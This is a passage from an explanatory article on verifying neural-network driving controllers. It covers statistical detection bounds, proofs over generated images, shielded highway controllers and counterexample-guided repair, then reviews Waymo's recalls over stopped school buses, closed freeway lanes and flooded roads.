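p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))).

At 50 m the probability of detection at each step is 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or about 0.18, so the detector misses the obstacle at about four steps out of five. The probability rises to exactly 0.50 at 35 m and about 0.92 at 10 m. At 30 m, the last point at which full braking could start in the example above, it is only about 0.62.

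Engineers don't know this curve for a real network, so they have to estimate it from images taken at known distances. The method does this in three stages.

The first step is to divide the distances into bins, such as 30 to 40 m. Within each bin, the share of images in which the network detected the obstacle estimates the detection probability. Earlier methods stopped here and treated this estimate as exact.

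The second stage replaces the share with a confidence interval to account for the limited number of images. The final result depends on every bin's interval being correct, so each interval needs a higher confidence level than the whole. For 95% confidence overall with five bins, the permitted 5% chance of error is divided by five, and each interval needs 99% confidence. If the artificial detector reports the obstacle in 500 of 1,000 images taken between 30 and 40 m, the 99% interval is about 0.46 to 0.54.

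That interval is for the average over the bin. The detector's true probability is 0.62 at 30 m and 0.38 at 40 m, both outside it. In the third stage, Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a logistic regression, a smooth S-shaped curve, to all the data, measure how much the curve changes across the bin, and extend the interval by that amount at each end. Here the change is about 0.24, so the interval becomes roughly 0.21 to 0.79, which includes the true probability at every distance in the bin.

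This interval is very wide, and narrower bins help only up to a point. With 1 m bins, the detection probability hardly changes within a bin, so the interval needs little widening to account for that change. But the same data then provide only 100 images per bin, and each of the 50 bins needs 99.9% confidence. Near 35 m, the interval would still be wide, at about 0.3 to 0.7.

These intervals go into an interval Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process moves from state to state partly by chance and partly through choices that have no probabilities attached. The interval version gives the probabilities as ranges. In the braking model, chance determines whether the network detects the obstacle. The choices come from rounding, because the model records only which small range of distances and speeds the car is in, and two cars in the same range may move to different ranges at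 the next step. A model checker, PRISM, then finds the lowest and highest probability of a safe stop over all the choices and all the values that the intervals allow. An engineer could put the lowest probability in a certificate.

Such a certificate depends heavily on how wide the intervals are. The earlier car, with two independent looks at a pedestrian, brakes with probability 0.99 if each look has exactly a 0.1 chance of a miss. If the engineer knows only that this chance is between 0.05 and 0.15, the probability of braking is between 0.9775 and 0.9975, so the engineer can't certify 0.99.

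Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, at the chosen confidence level, the true probability of safety lies within the computed range. The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes across each bin at least as much as the true detection probability does. They say the assumption mostly held in their experiments and leave the theory for later work. It would fail for a network that detected obstacles well at 33 m and 37 m but badly at 35 m, because a smooth curve would miss the dip.

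### 330 crashes in 500 simulated runs

The group then tested the method in CARLA with YOLO11, a widely used object-detection network, and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They drove towards the Prius 500 times at a steady 6 m/s from about 210 m away and collected 181,000 images with known distances. They used these images to estimate the detection probabilities and compute a range for the probability of safety. They then switched on the braking controller and ran 500 separate trials, each starting 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 trials (66%), which gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the crash probability.

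They compared four ways of turning the image data into detection probabilities, each with several bin widths. The table shows when the predicted range for the probability of safety contained the observed probability.

| Detection probability in each bin | Artificial detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured share, treated as exact | much like the next row, with narrower ranges | never |
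| Confidence interval, not widened | only with very small bins | only with small bins |
| Confidence interval of the fitted curve | almost the same results as the true probabilities | not with small bins |
| Confidence interval, widened | with every bin width | with every bin width |

The third method, which takes its probabilities straight from the fitted curve, did well on the artificial detector because that detector's true probabilities follow exactly this type of curve, while YOLO11's do not. If the group had tested only the artificial detector, this method might have looked like the best of the four, since it was as reliable as the widened intervals there and much more precise.

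The braking system was not a product, and its crash rate of 66% would be unacceptable in a car that people drive. The experiment tested whether the group could predict the crash rate, and a bad braking system is more useful for this than a good one. If the true probability of safety had been 0.999, 500 runs would most likely have produced no crashes, and the group could not have told which method was right. For the same reason, the experiment provides little direct evidence about how the method performs when the probability of safety is near 0.99 or above, as a certificate would require.

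A wide range is also more likely to contain the true value than a narrow one, and a range from 0 to 1 always contains it. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges are quite conservative with large bins. On the artificial detector, the ranges still contained the true value when the team applied only 70% of the widening, so the ranges could perhaps be narrower.

Some of that extra width may be hiding an error in the confidence intervals, which treat the images as independent even though each approach supplied about 360 of them, roughly one every 60 cm. The model also treats misses at each step as independent, whereas real misses tend to come together, as they did in the fog, and a long series of misses is much more dangerous than the same number scattered over the approach. The widened ranges still held in CARLA, but they might not hold on real roads, where light and weather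 vary more from one approach to the next.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* describes a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's heading from camera images, and its figures show how large such an effect could be. The network is right for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. If half the taxiing takes place in the dark, its average accuracy is about 73%. Treating errors as independent at the average rate gives a 0.16% chance of five wrong estimates in a row. But nearly all such sequences occur in the dark, where the chance is 2.1%, so the overall chance is about 1%, more than six times as high. To avoid this error, the paper builds a separate table of probabilities for each lighting condition and bounds the risk for any order in which the conditions might occur. This works only for conditions that somebody has thought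 of and collected images for.

### Proofs over generated images

Another approach keeps the images but replaces the camera with a program that generates them. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) applies it to a different braking controller, which estimates the distance to a stopped vehicle from a 32 × 32 pixel image and then chooses a braking force. The program is a GAN, trained on example images, that produces an image from the true distance and four extra numbers. Changing the four numbers changes the image but not the distance, so they represent everything else that might vary in the scene.

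The generator is a neural network, so Cai and colleagues can combine it with the controller and the equations of motion into one large network that takes the car's state and the four numbers as input. Existing tools can then prove statements about every image the generator can produce from a given range of inputs. Unlike the method based on detection probabilities, this approach gives a proof with no remaining probability of failure, at least for the generated images.

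They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells and examined whether the car always stops in time from each one. With 20 control steps a second, simulation found collisions from 3,463 cells. Some of these collisions are unavoidable, since no car can stop from 30 m/s in a metre or two. They proved 2,669 cells safe, and the other 3,868 remained undecided.

The undecided cells are largely a result of rounding. Each time it rounds, the method replaces the set of states the car could be in with all the cells that set touches. A slow car moves only a small fraction of a cell in a twentieth of a second, but if it might cross a boundary, the method has to include the whole next cell. After enough repetitions, the computed set reaches the obstacle even for an almost stationary car. When the group rounded after every control step, they could not prove any cell safe. Chaining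 copies of the network together let them round less often, and they proved 384 cells safe by rounding every two steps and 2,669 by rounding every three. Longer chains took too much computing.

Reducing the number of control steps from 20 a second to 5 made the car slightly less safe. It collided from 3,617 cells instead of 3,463 because the controller reacted less often. But the number of cells proved safe rose from 2,669 to 6,035, because there were fewer steps at which to round. An engineer who chose the design with the larger proven region would therefore have chosen the less safe one.

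Two years later, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) reported in *Closing the Loop* that a new verification tool, CLIPPER, proved 1,116 of the 3,868 undecided cells safe and left the other 2,752 undecided. It appears that 1,105 of the 1,116 needed no analysis of the neural network. In those cells the car is so slow or so far away that drag alone would stop it before it reached the obstacle.

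These 1,105 proofs are a less impressive demonstration of the tool, but they are the most likely to hold on a real road because they depend on the equations of motion, not the images, and so remain valid whatever the camera records. The reliability of the other proofs depends on how closely the generator's images match those from a real camera.

Cai and colleagues state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. They offer the method as a way to go beyond simulation and testing, and it does cover every image in a defined set, which sampling cannot do. But that set is small. According to the generator's specification, the four extra numbers come from a standard normal distribution, so each usually lies between −2 and 2. The proofs cover only values between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw would put all four in that range about four times in a billion, so the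 proofs probably cover little more than one typical image for each distance, with slight variations. The group lists larger ranges among the improvements that will need faster tools.

Even with the full range, the generator can only produce the kinds of images it has learned to imitate. If fog or overturned lorries are missing from the training images, there is no reason to expect them in the generated ones. The first model of the racing car's LiDAR similarly left out reflected rays.

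A proof about generated images still carries over to real ones that look different if, at every distance and speed, the controller responds to each real image with a braking force that it would also produce for some generated image. Engineers could check this on a test track by recording images at known distances and comparing the braking forces.

Such a check would test only a sample of images. If 299 independently chosen images all passed, that would again show, with 95% confidence, only that at least 99% of images pass. A three-second stop at 20 images a second uses 60 images. If 1% of images fell outside the range, independently of each other, about 45% of stops would include at least one such image. The proof would not cover those stops, although a single such image would not usually cause a collision.

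## A highway controller with no crashes in 1,000 tests

The main difficulty with emergency braking was the camera. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) avoids this difficulty by studying a neural network that receives the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars. The network drives in a single lane of a simulated highway and repeatedly chooses to brake, coast or accelerate. The task came from a challenge for ABZ 2025, a formal methods conference. The challenge supplied a written specification and a simulator called highway-env.

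One network had no crashes in 1,000 runs in ordinary traffic, but crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car ahead braked hard. A second network, trained with much more emergency braking, had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car, but verification still found thousands of starting situations from which it crashed.

### A condition under which braking is always enough

Prebet and colleagues wrote their proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X checks every step. Other researchers have used the same logic on ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system.

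The proof depends on one condition: if both cars braked to a stop now, they would not touch. Let x and v be the position and speed of the controlled car, y and w those of the car ahead, and L the length of a car. The condition is

x + v²/(2b) + L < y + w²/(2B)

In this formula, b is the deceleration that the controlled car's brakes can always deliver, and B is the maximum deceleration of the car ahead. The left side is where the controlled car would stop, plus one car length, and the right side is where the car ahead would stop.

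Suppose both cars are 5 m long and travelling at 30 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and B = 7.5 m/s². The controlled car needs 90 m to stop and the car ahead needs 60 m, so their positions must be more than 35 m apart, which is the 30 m difference plus one car length. The controlled car is then safe if it brakes immediately.

Coasting and accelerating need more room than braking, because the network might not select another action for up to T seconds. If T is 1 second, a coasting car covers another 30 m before it can start to brake, so the distance must be more than 65 m. A car that accelerates at 5 m/s² covers 32.5 m in that second and reaches 35 m/s, from which it needs 122.5 m to stop. It travels 155 m altogether, so the distance must be more than 100 m. At 80 m the car may therefore coast or brake, but not accelerate, and at 50 m it has to brake.

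A permitted action keeps the condition true until the next decision, whatever the car ahead does within its limits. So if the condition holds at the start, it holds after every decision, on a trip of any length.

KeYmaera X checks this argument in under a minute, whereas the racing car's proof, which had to cover every steering decision, took hundreds of hours. The highway proof does not involve a network and applies to any controller that chooses only permitted actions. However, somebody has to find the right condition first. For two cars in one lane, the condition follows from school physics, but it is much less obvious for a car that steers round a corner using 21 laser readings.

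The remaining task is to check that the network chooses only permitted actions. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) had shown how to do this in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. A verification tool checks whether the network's choice is permitted for every combination of positions and speeds that satisfies the condition. An open-loop check of single decisions would normally prove little about a whole drive, but it is enough here because the other proof already covers the motion between decisions.

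Most tools for verifying networks accept only linear constraints, but stopping distances contain squared speeds. Teuber and colleagues built NCubeV, which can handle these squared terms. If a network fails the check, NCubeV can also list every region of inputs where the network makes a forbidden choice. These are definite violations of the condition, unlike the undecided cells in the braking study, which might have been safe.

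### Two networks and their counterexamples

The larger network has two layers of 256 neurons and learned in highway-env's ordinary traffic. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs there, a result that Prebet and colleagues describe as promising in their slides. NCubeV then analyzed the network for 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 counterexample regions, each with one representative situation. When the group ran the simulator from these situations, the network crashed 538 times in ordinary traffic. Braking would have prevented all 538 crashes.

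They next tested the network on 1,000 random starts in which the car ahead made an emergency stop, and the network crashed in 996 of them. Every start satisfied the stopping condition, so a controller that braked in time would have avoided every crash.

The network had little chance to learn this. The other cars in highway-env follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which traffic researchers developed to study congestion, and they rarely brake hard. The simulator always gave the network's own car full braking power, although the specification allows weaker brakes. That car had the weaker brakes in the test behind a braking car, so the 996 crashes reflect both its brakes and the hard braking ahead. The simulator also seemed to start its runs from only a small part of the range the specification allows.

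The group changed the training for the smaller network, which had two layers of 16 neurons. At least 80% of training runs started from situations that satisfied the condition. At each decision step, each of the other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, which gave it an 80% chance of starting one within ten steps. The group also simplified the task by fixing the controlled car's braking at 5 m/s².

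| | Larger network | Smaller network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes in 1,000 random runs, ordinary traffic | 0 | not reported |
| Crashes in 1,000 random runs, car ahead brakes hard | 996 | 0 |
| Cars included in the verification | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from representative starts, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from representative starts, car ahead brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

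### How 0 in 1,000 fits with 8,713 crashes

The formula for failure-free tests gives 95% confidence, after 1,000 runs without a crash, that the smaller network crashes in fewer than about 0.3% of runs. *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, addresses the same challenge and gives the standard length of a run as 40 simulated seconds. At that length, a crash rate of 0.3% would still mean a crash about every four hours of driving.

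The bound also holds only for runs drawn in the same way as the test runs. Prebet and colleagues used the simulator to generate starts and discarded those that did not satisfy the stopping condition. They had to put fewer cars on the road to get enough qualifying starts. The verification covered every start that satisfied the condition, however unlikely the simulator was to produce it, and allowed the car ahead to do anything within its physical limits. Its main restriction was that each additional car had to be faster than the one behind it.

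The smaller network crashed from 8,713 of 11,059 representative starts, or 79%, but this does not mean that it would crash on 79% of drives. Each region contributes one start, regardless of its size or how often traffic produces it. Suppose a random start had a 0.1% chance of falling in one of these regions, and the network crashed from every start in them. A test of 1,000 runs would still have a 37% chance of showing no crashes.

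Such a percentage can be misleading, as a comparison of the two networks shows. Behind a braking car, the larger network crashed from 24% of its representative starts and the smaller one from 79%, but in random runs the larger one crashed 99.6% of the time and the smaller one never did. The 24% and 79% are also not strictly comparable, because the two verifications covered different numbers of cars. The number of regions also depends on how the tool divides the inputs, since it may report one dangerous area as many small pieces.

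A counterexample doesn't always lead to a crash either. In the example above, a network that coasts at 50 m violates the condition, but the cars collide only if the car ahead brakes hard before the network does. This is probably why fewer than half of the smaller network's counterexamples led to crashes in ordinary traffic.

The clean test and the counterexamples are both correct, and which matters more depends on where the car will drive. If real traffic had the same mix of situations as the test, an engineer could rely on the 0.3%. But the larger network's record in ordinary traffic was just as clean, and it became almost useless when the car ahead braked hard. An engineer can at least use the counterexamples to learn which situations to worry about before the car encounters them.

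### Crashes caused by the simulator

The group checked whether braking from the start would have prevented each of the smaller network's crashes. In 181 of the crashes in ordinary traffic and 40 of those behind a braking car, the simulated car crashed even when it braked from the start, an outcome the proof had ruled out.

The cause was the simulator's time step. The proof treats motion as continuous, but highway-env uses Euler's method, which moves each car in small jumps. Suppose a car brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s², and at each step the simulator moves it at its old speed for a tenth of a second, then reduces the speed. The true stopping distance is 40 m, but the simulated car travels 41 m. With steps of a hundredth of a second, it travels 40.1 m. The simulated car would therefore hit an obstacle 40.5 m away with the longer step but not with the shorter one.

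When Prebet and colleagues used finer steps, the braking car no longer crashed. The network still crashed in almost all of these cases, so the artefact explains very few of its crashes.

Before training either network, the group had found a more serious mismatch. In the written specification, braking always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's supplied configuration, the "brake" action lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, braking lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to the networks supplied with the challenge, even if they had passed every check. The group therefore switched the simulator to direct control of acceleration and trained its own networks.

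The highway model was stricter than the simulator, unlike the racing car's model, which proved too optimistic in the real hallway. The proof revealed weaknesses that had not appeared in simulation. Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env in its present form is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They also acknowledge that when a model and a simulator disagree, the model is not always right. They followed the written specification, but many projects don't have one that could settle such a disagreement.

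### Shields and what they assume

An engineer who cannot verify a network can still use the same condition in a shield, which checks each action just before the car carries it out and replaces any action that the condition forbids. The shield doesn't need to analyse the network, so the network's size doesn't matter.

Prebet and colleagues tested two shields on the larger network. VeriPhy brakes whenever the network's choice is forbidden. Justified Speculative Control takes the network's highest-ranked permitted action, so a car that may not accelerate can sometimes coast. With either shield, the network had no crashes in 1,000 runs in ordinary traffic and none in 1,000 runs behind a braking car, where it had crashed 99.6% of the time without a shield.

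In ordinary traffic, VeriPhy lowered the network's average reward slightly, from 17.63 to 16.72, and Justified Speculative Control left it unchanged. Behind a braking car, both shields raised it from 5.44 to 16.47.

The clean runs alone would again support only the claim that the crash rate is below 0.3%. The case for the shields is stronger because a proof explains why the runs were clean, but the proof holds only if the positions and speeds are correct, the brakes deliver at least b, and the car ahead brakes no harder than B. The shield must also run at least every T seconds and start from a situation in which braking can still prevent a crash. If a camera failed to detect the car ahead, the shield would not brake for it.

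Some of these assumptions did not hold exactly even in the simulator. Justified Speculative Control normally checks that the surroundings behave as the model predicts, and intervenes only while they do. Highway-env departed from the model so often that this check would have switched off the shield in most situations. The group therefore reduced it to a check that the stopping condition still held, and loosened its speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced impossible speeds. Their version of VeriPhy was a Python program that lacked the full version's verified translation into machine code. These compromises were sensible for an experiment, but they mean the proof does not fully cover the shields the group tested.

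Bombarda and colleagues tested a similar shield on the networks supplied with the challenge, including some that its creators had trained to crash. They extended the runs to 100 seconds. There were 210 crashes in 400 runs without the shield, 200 of them by the networks trained to crash, and one crash in 800 runs with it.

That crash happened on a three-lane road. The controlled car could observe only the four nearest cars ahead, so it did not detect the nearest car in its own lane until it had overtaken a car in another lane. By then, one decision per second was too slow. With two decisions per second, the same set-up had no crashes in 100 runs. But a system that crashed in 2% of runs would still have a 13% chance of completing 100 runs without a crash. The group accept that rare failures may remain.

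A lack of crashes can also be a poor measure of success. With the strictest shield, one of the networks had no crashes, but the car covered only about 80 m in 100 seconds. The shield made the car drop back until no other car was in view and then stopped intervening, after which the network braked to a standstill on an empty road.

Excessive caution can also come from the shield's model. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note that a shield needs an accurate model of everything that affects safety, and that engineers who lack one have to assume the worst. In the example with two cars at 30 m/s, if engineers assume the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs a distance of 35 m even if it brakes immediately. If it can actually brake at 7.5 m/s², 5 m would be enough.

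Feng and colleagues therefore design shields that start with cautious limits and relax them as measurements come in. One of their examples is a train whose real acceleration differs from the commanded one by an unknown amount. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee is probabilistic and leaves a small chance of failure.

### Repairing a controller with its counterexamples

Prebet and colleagues retrained the controller with more emergency braking in general, not with the specific situations NCubeV had found. Using those situations directly is an obvious next step, and two groups reported results with similar methods in November 2026.

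In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) alternate between verification and training. When verification fails, they trace each violation back to earlier states from which the controller might still have avoided it. Half of the next round of training starts from those states. Their controllers are decision trees, which are easier to verify than neural networks.

The method was tested on two standard control problems. In MountainCarContinuous, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the specification requires it to reach the top within 200 steps from every permitted start. The method turned a failing controller into a verified one in 53 of 60 runs. In CartPole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, the average number of steps verified as safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, still less than half of the required 200.

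The CartPole results also show that high reward is a poor guide to safety. One controller earned a nearly perfect reward but was verified as safe for only 27 steps. It may be safer than this suggests, since verification can fail even when a controller is safe.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, argue against retraining because it can change the controller everywhere and introduce new failures. They also argue against simply blocking the last action before a crash, which may be too late if the car is already going too fast for any next action to prevent the crash. Their method, ReachECO, steps back from the failure one decision at a time until it finds a point where different actions would have kept the car safe. It then changes the controller only in the small regions of states where this is necessary. The method works on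 controllers that divide all possible states into a finite number of cells and assign one action to each.

ReachECO repaired all five cruise controllers, and the repaired versions passed verification covering unlimited time. Repair and verification took about 19 seconds per controller when the method was given only the definition of a collision. Retraining on counterexamples from NCubeV also produced verified controllers, but it took about half an hour on average and required specifying in advance the states from which a collision was unavoidable. Another retraining method, also given only the definition of a collision, never produced a controller that was safe in every test run.

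Another of Kresse and colleagues' controllers, which resembles the smaller highway network, steers a simulated car. It had no unsafe runs in 1,000 tests, yet verification found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification. The test runs had almost never visited some of the changed cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether those rarely visited cells contained rare failures or false alarms. Prebet and colleagues, by contrast, confirmed thousands of their counterexamples by simulating the crashes.

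The repaired cruise controllers have no guarantee behind a car that brakes, because in their model the car ahead keeps a constant speed.

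## Driverless taxis on public roads

Each simulated highway controller went through tests of 1,000 runs. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, completes more than half a million trips a week on American roads, or about 1,000 every twenty minutes. At that rate, a fault that affects one trip in 250,000 causes about two incidents a week.

Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. But in 2025 and 2026 they drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and both kinds of incident continued after Waymo changed its software to prevent them.

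### Who approves a driverless taxi

In the United States, no federal authority approves a new car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags but do not include a driving test. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), acts mainly after cars go on sale, by investigating defects and overseeing recalls. A recall of driving software is usually an update that the company sends to its cars.

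States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for driverless testing and for commercial deployment. Rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 also let it impose targeted restrictions on a fleet and let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

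In the European Union, a national authority must examine and approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. Rules from 2022 extend this type approval to the driving systems of fully automated vehicles.

In either system, much of the evidence comes from the company, which presents it in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo writes its own safety case, and the full document with its test results is not public. Before entering a new city, Waymo runs closed-course trials and then tests in phases on public roads, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

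### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the rate per mile is F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. If miles are independent, the calculation behind the 299 test runs also gives the number of miles n without a death that would show, with 95% confidence, a rate no higher than F:

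(1 − F)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / F ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance. At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, that distance would fall to about 250 million miles.

More precise claims require much more driving. Measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate a car's safety by test driving before they release it.

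Ten years later, Waymo's fleet has driven about the distance in the first calculation. The company's published city totals add up to 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. In an earlier update, Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in July and reached roughly 360 million by early December.

The calculation assumes that nobody dies, so it does not quite settle the question. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in one of the other vehicles died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the human rate counts deaths regardless of who caused them. The same method requires about 435 million miles if there is one death and 578 million if there are two. However, counting every death in a crash that involves a Waymo is rather strict,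 because the national rate counts each death only once even if several vehicles were involved.

These miles also came after deployment, with the public on the roads and in the cars, so they don't contradict Kalra and Paddock. The formula assumes that every mile tests the same unchanged system, but Waymo regularly changes its software. The fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and a software release in August introduced a fault that none of those miles could have revealed.

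### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, and stay stopped until the signals stop. Waymo's software also has features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, it sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. The priority-vehicle features had not caused this behaviour before. Waymo described the interaction between these features and the new predictions in its recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

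The first event that Waymo traced to the fault happened on 22 September 2025, and Waymo found it by monitoring its fleet. NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about an incident that happened in Atlanta on the same date. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off, and past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

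Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. In the nine weeks after the release became widespread, the fleet drove about 18 million miles, or about 1.5 million miles per citation, a distance that would take an average American more than a century to drive.

The citations probably miss many incidents. Austin's school district, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses according to School Transportation News, documented 19 violations. Schools in Atlanta recorded six. A city without cameras could have had just as many and recorded none. Waymo has not published the most useful figure, which is the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which its cars drove on.

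Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated every affected car so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for the school bus. On 2 December it decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles, after its Safety Board had also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

The incidents continued. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the Austin school district complained that five violations occurred after Waymo reassured it about the software in a letter of 5 November. These violations are weak evidence against the fix, because the update only began to reach the cars that day. An incident on 12 January 2026 is stronger evidence, because every car had received the update by then.

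*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. An empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

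This failure differed from the one in the recall because the car had stopped and requested the right information, but a human assistant gave the wrong answer. Waymo could have tested the updated software thoroughly and still missed this, because the complete system includes the assistant.

Another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the 2025 fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

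These statements are compatible because the rate per mile may have fallen even though most of the incidents came after the update. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, and the fleet has driven many more miles since. Outsiders can't check whether the rate fell because NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

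### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in late 2025. In six events on 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger on one such trip that month, told CBS News that the car sped up among the construction signs and lights (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

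Waymo again restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first explanation resembles the school bus fault. Avoiding hazards and not blocking a bus are sensible aims, but they are dangerous when the software ranks them above something more important. Engineers who tested each aim separately might have found nothing wrong.

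The update made the car better at recognizing construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made it easier for remote assistants to help. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

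On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the new incidents had happened despite the corrections Waymo made after May. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed another recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported the next day that Waymo was still working on the remedy.

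The 11 autumn incidents took place over 40 days, during which the fleet made nearly 3 million trips. That is about one incident per 260,000 trips. Showing with 95% confidence before release that the rate was this low would have taken about 780,000 trips without an incident. The rate per closed lane must be much higher, since most trips never come near one, but Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars handled correctly.

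The incidents also came in groups. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same row of cones, so the failures were not independent. An average risk per trip therefore means little for the fleet, as it does for the car that fails only when a low sun shines on a wet road.

### A hidden police officer and a flooded road

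Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerned traffic officers. On 8 May 2026 an officer at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November.

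The car appears to have treated the instruction as over once the officer was out of sight. The emergency braking controller in the CARLA experiment had a similar weakness, since it braked only while its network detected the obstacle. A test would reveal this fault only if it continued after the car stopped, until something hid the officer.

Waymo's cars had a different problem on flooded roads. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo entered a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explained that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting water that could be too deep to cross, so a car could detect the water and still drive into it. Waymo added restrictions for bad weather and changed its maps the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags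 major safety issue*. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the first restrictions had apparently not been enough.

### Whether a fix works

Waymo's recall filings give dates, numbers of vehicles and a description of each fault, but very little about testing. The school bus filing mentions only that the update followed "successful validation". It doesn't state whether Waymo had tested the August release on stopped school buses, how many encounters it simulated or staged, or what result would have counted as a failure. Comparable details are missing for the construction zone correction.

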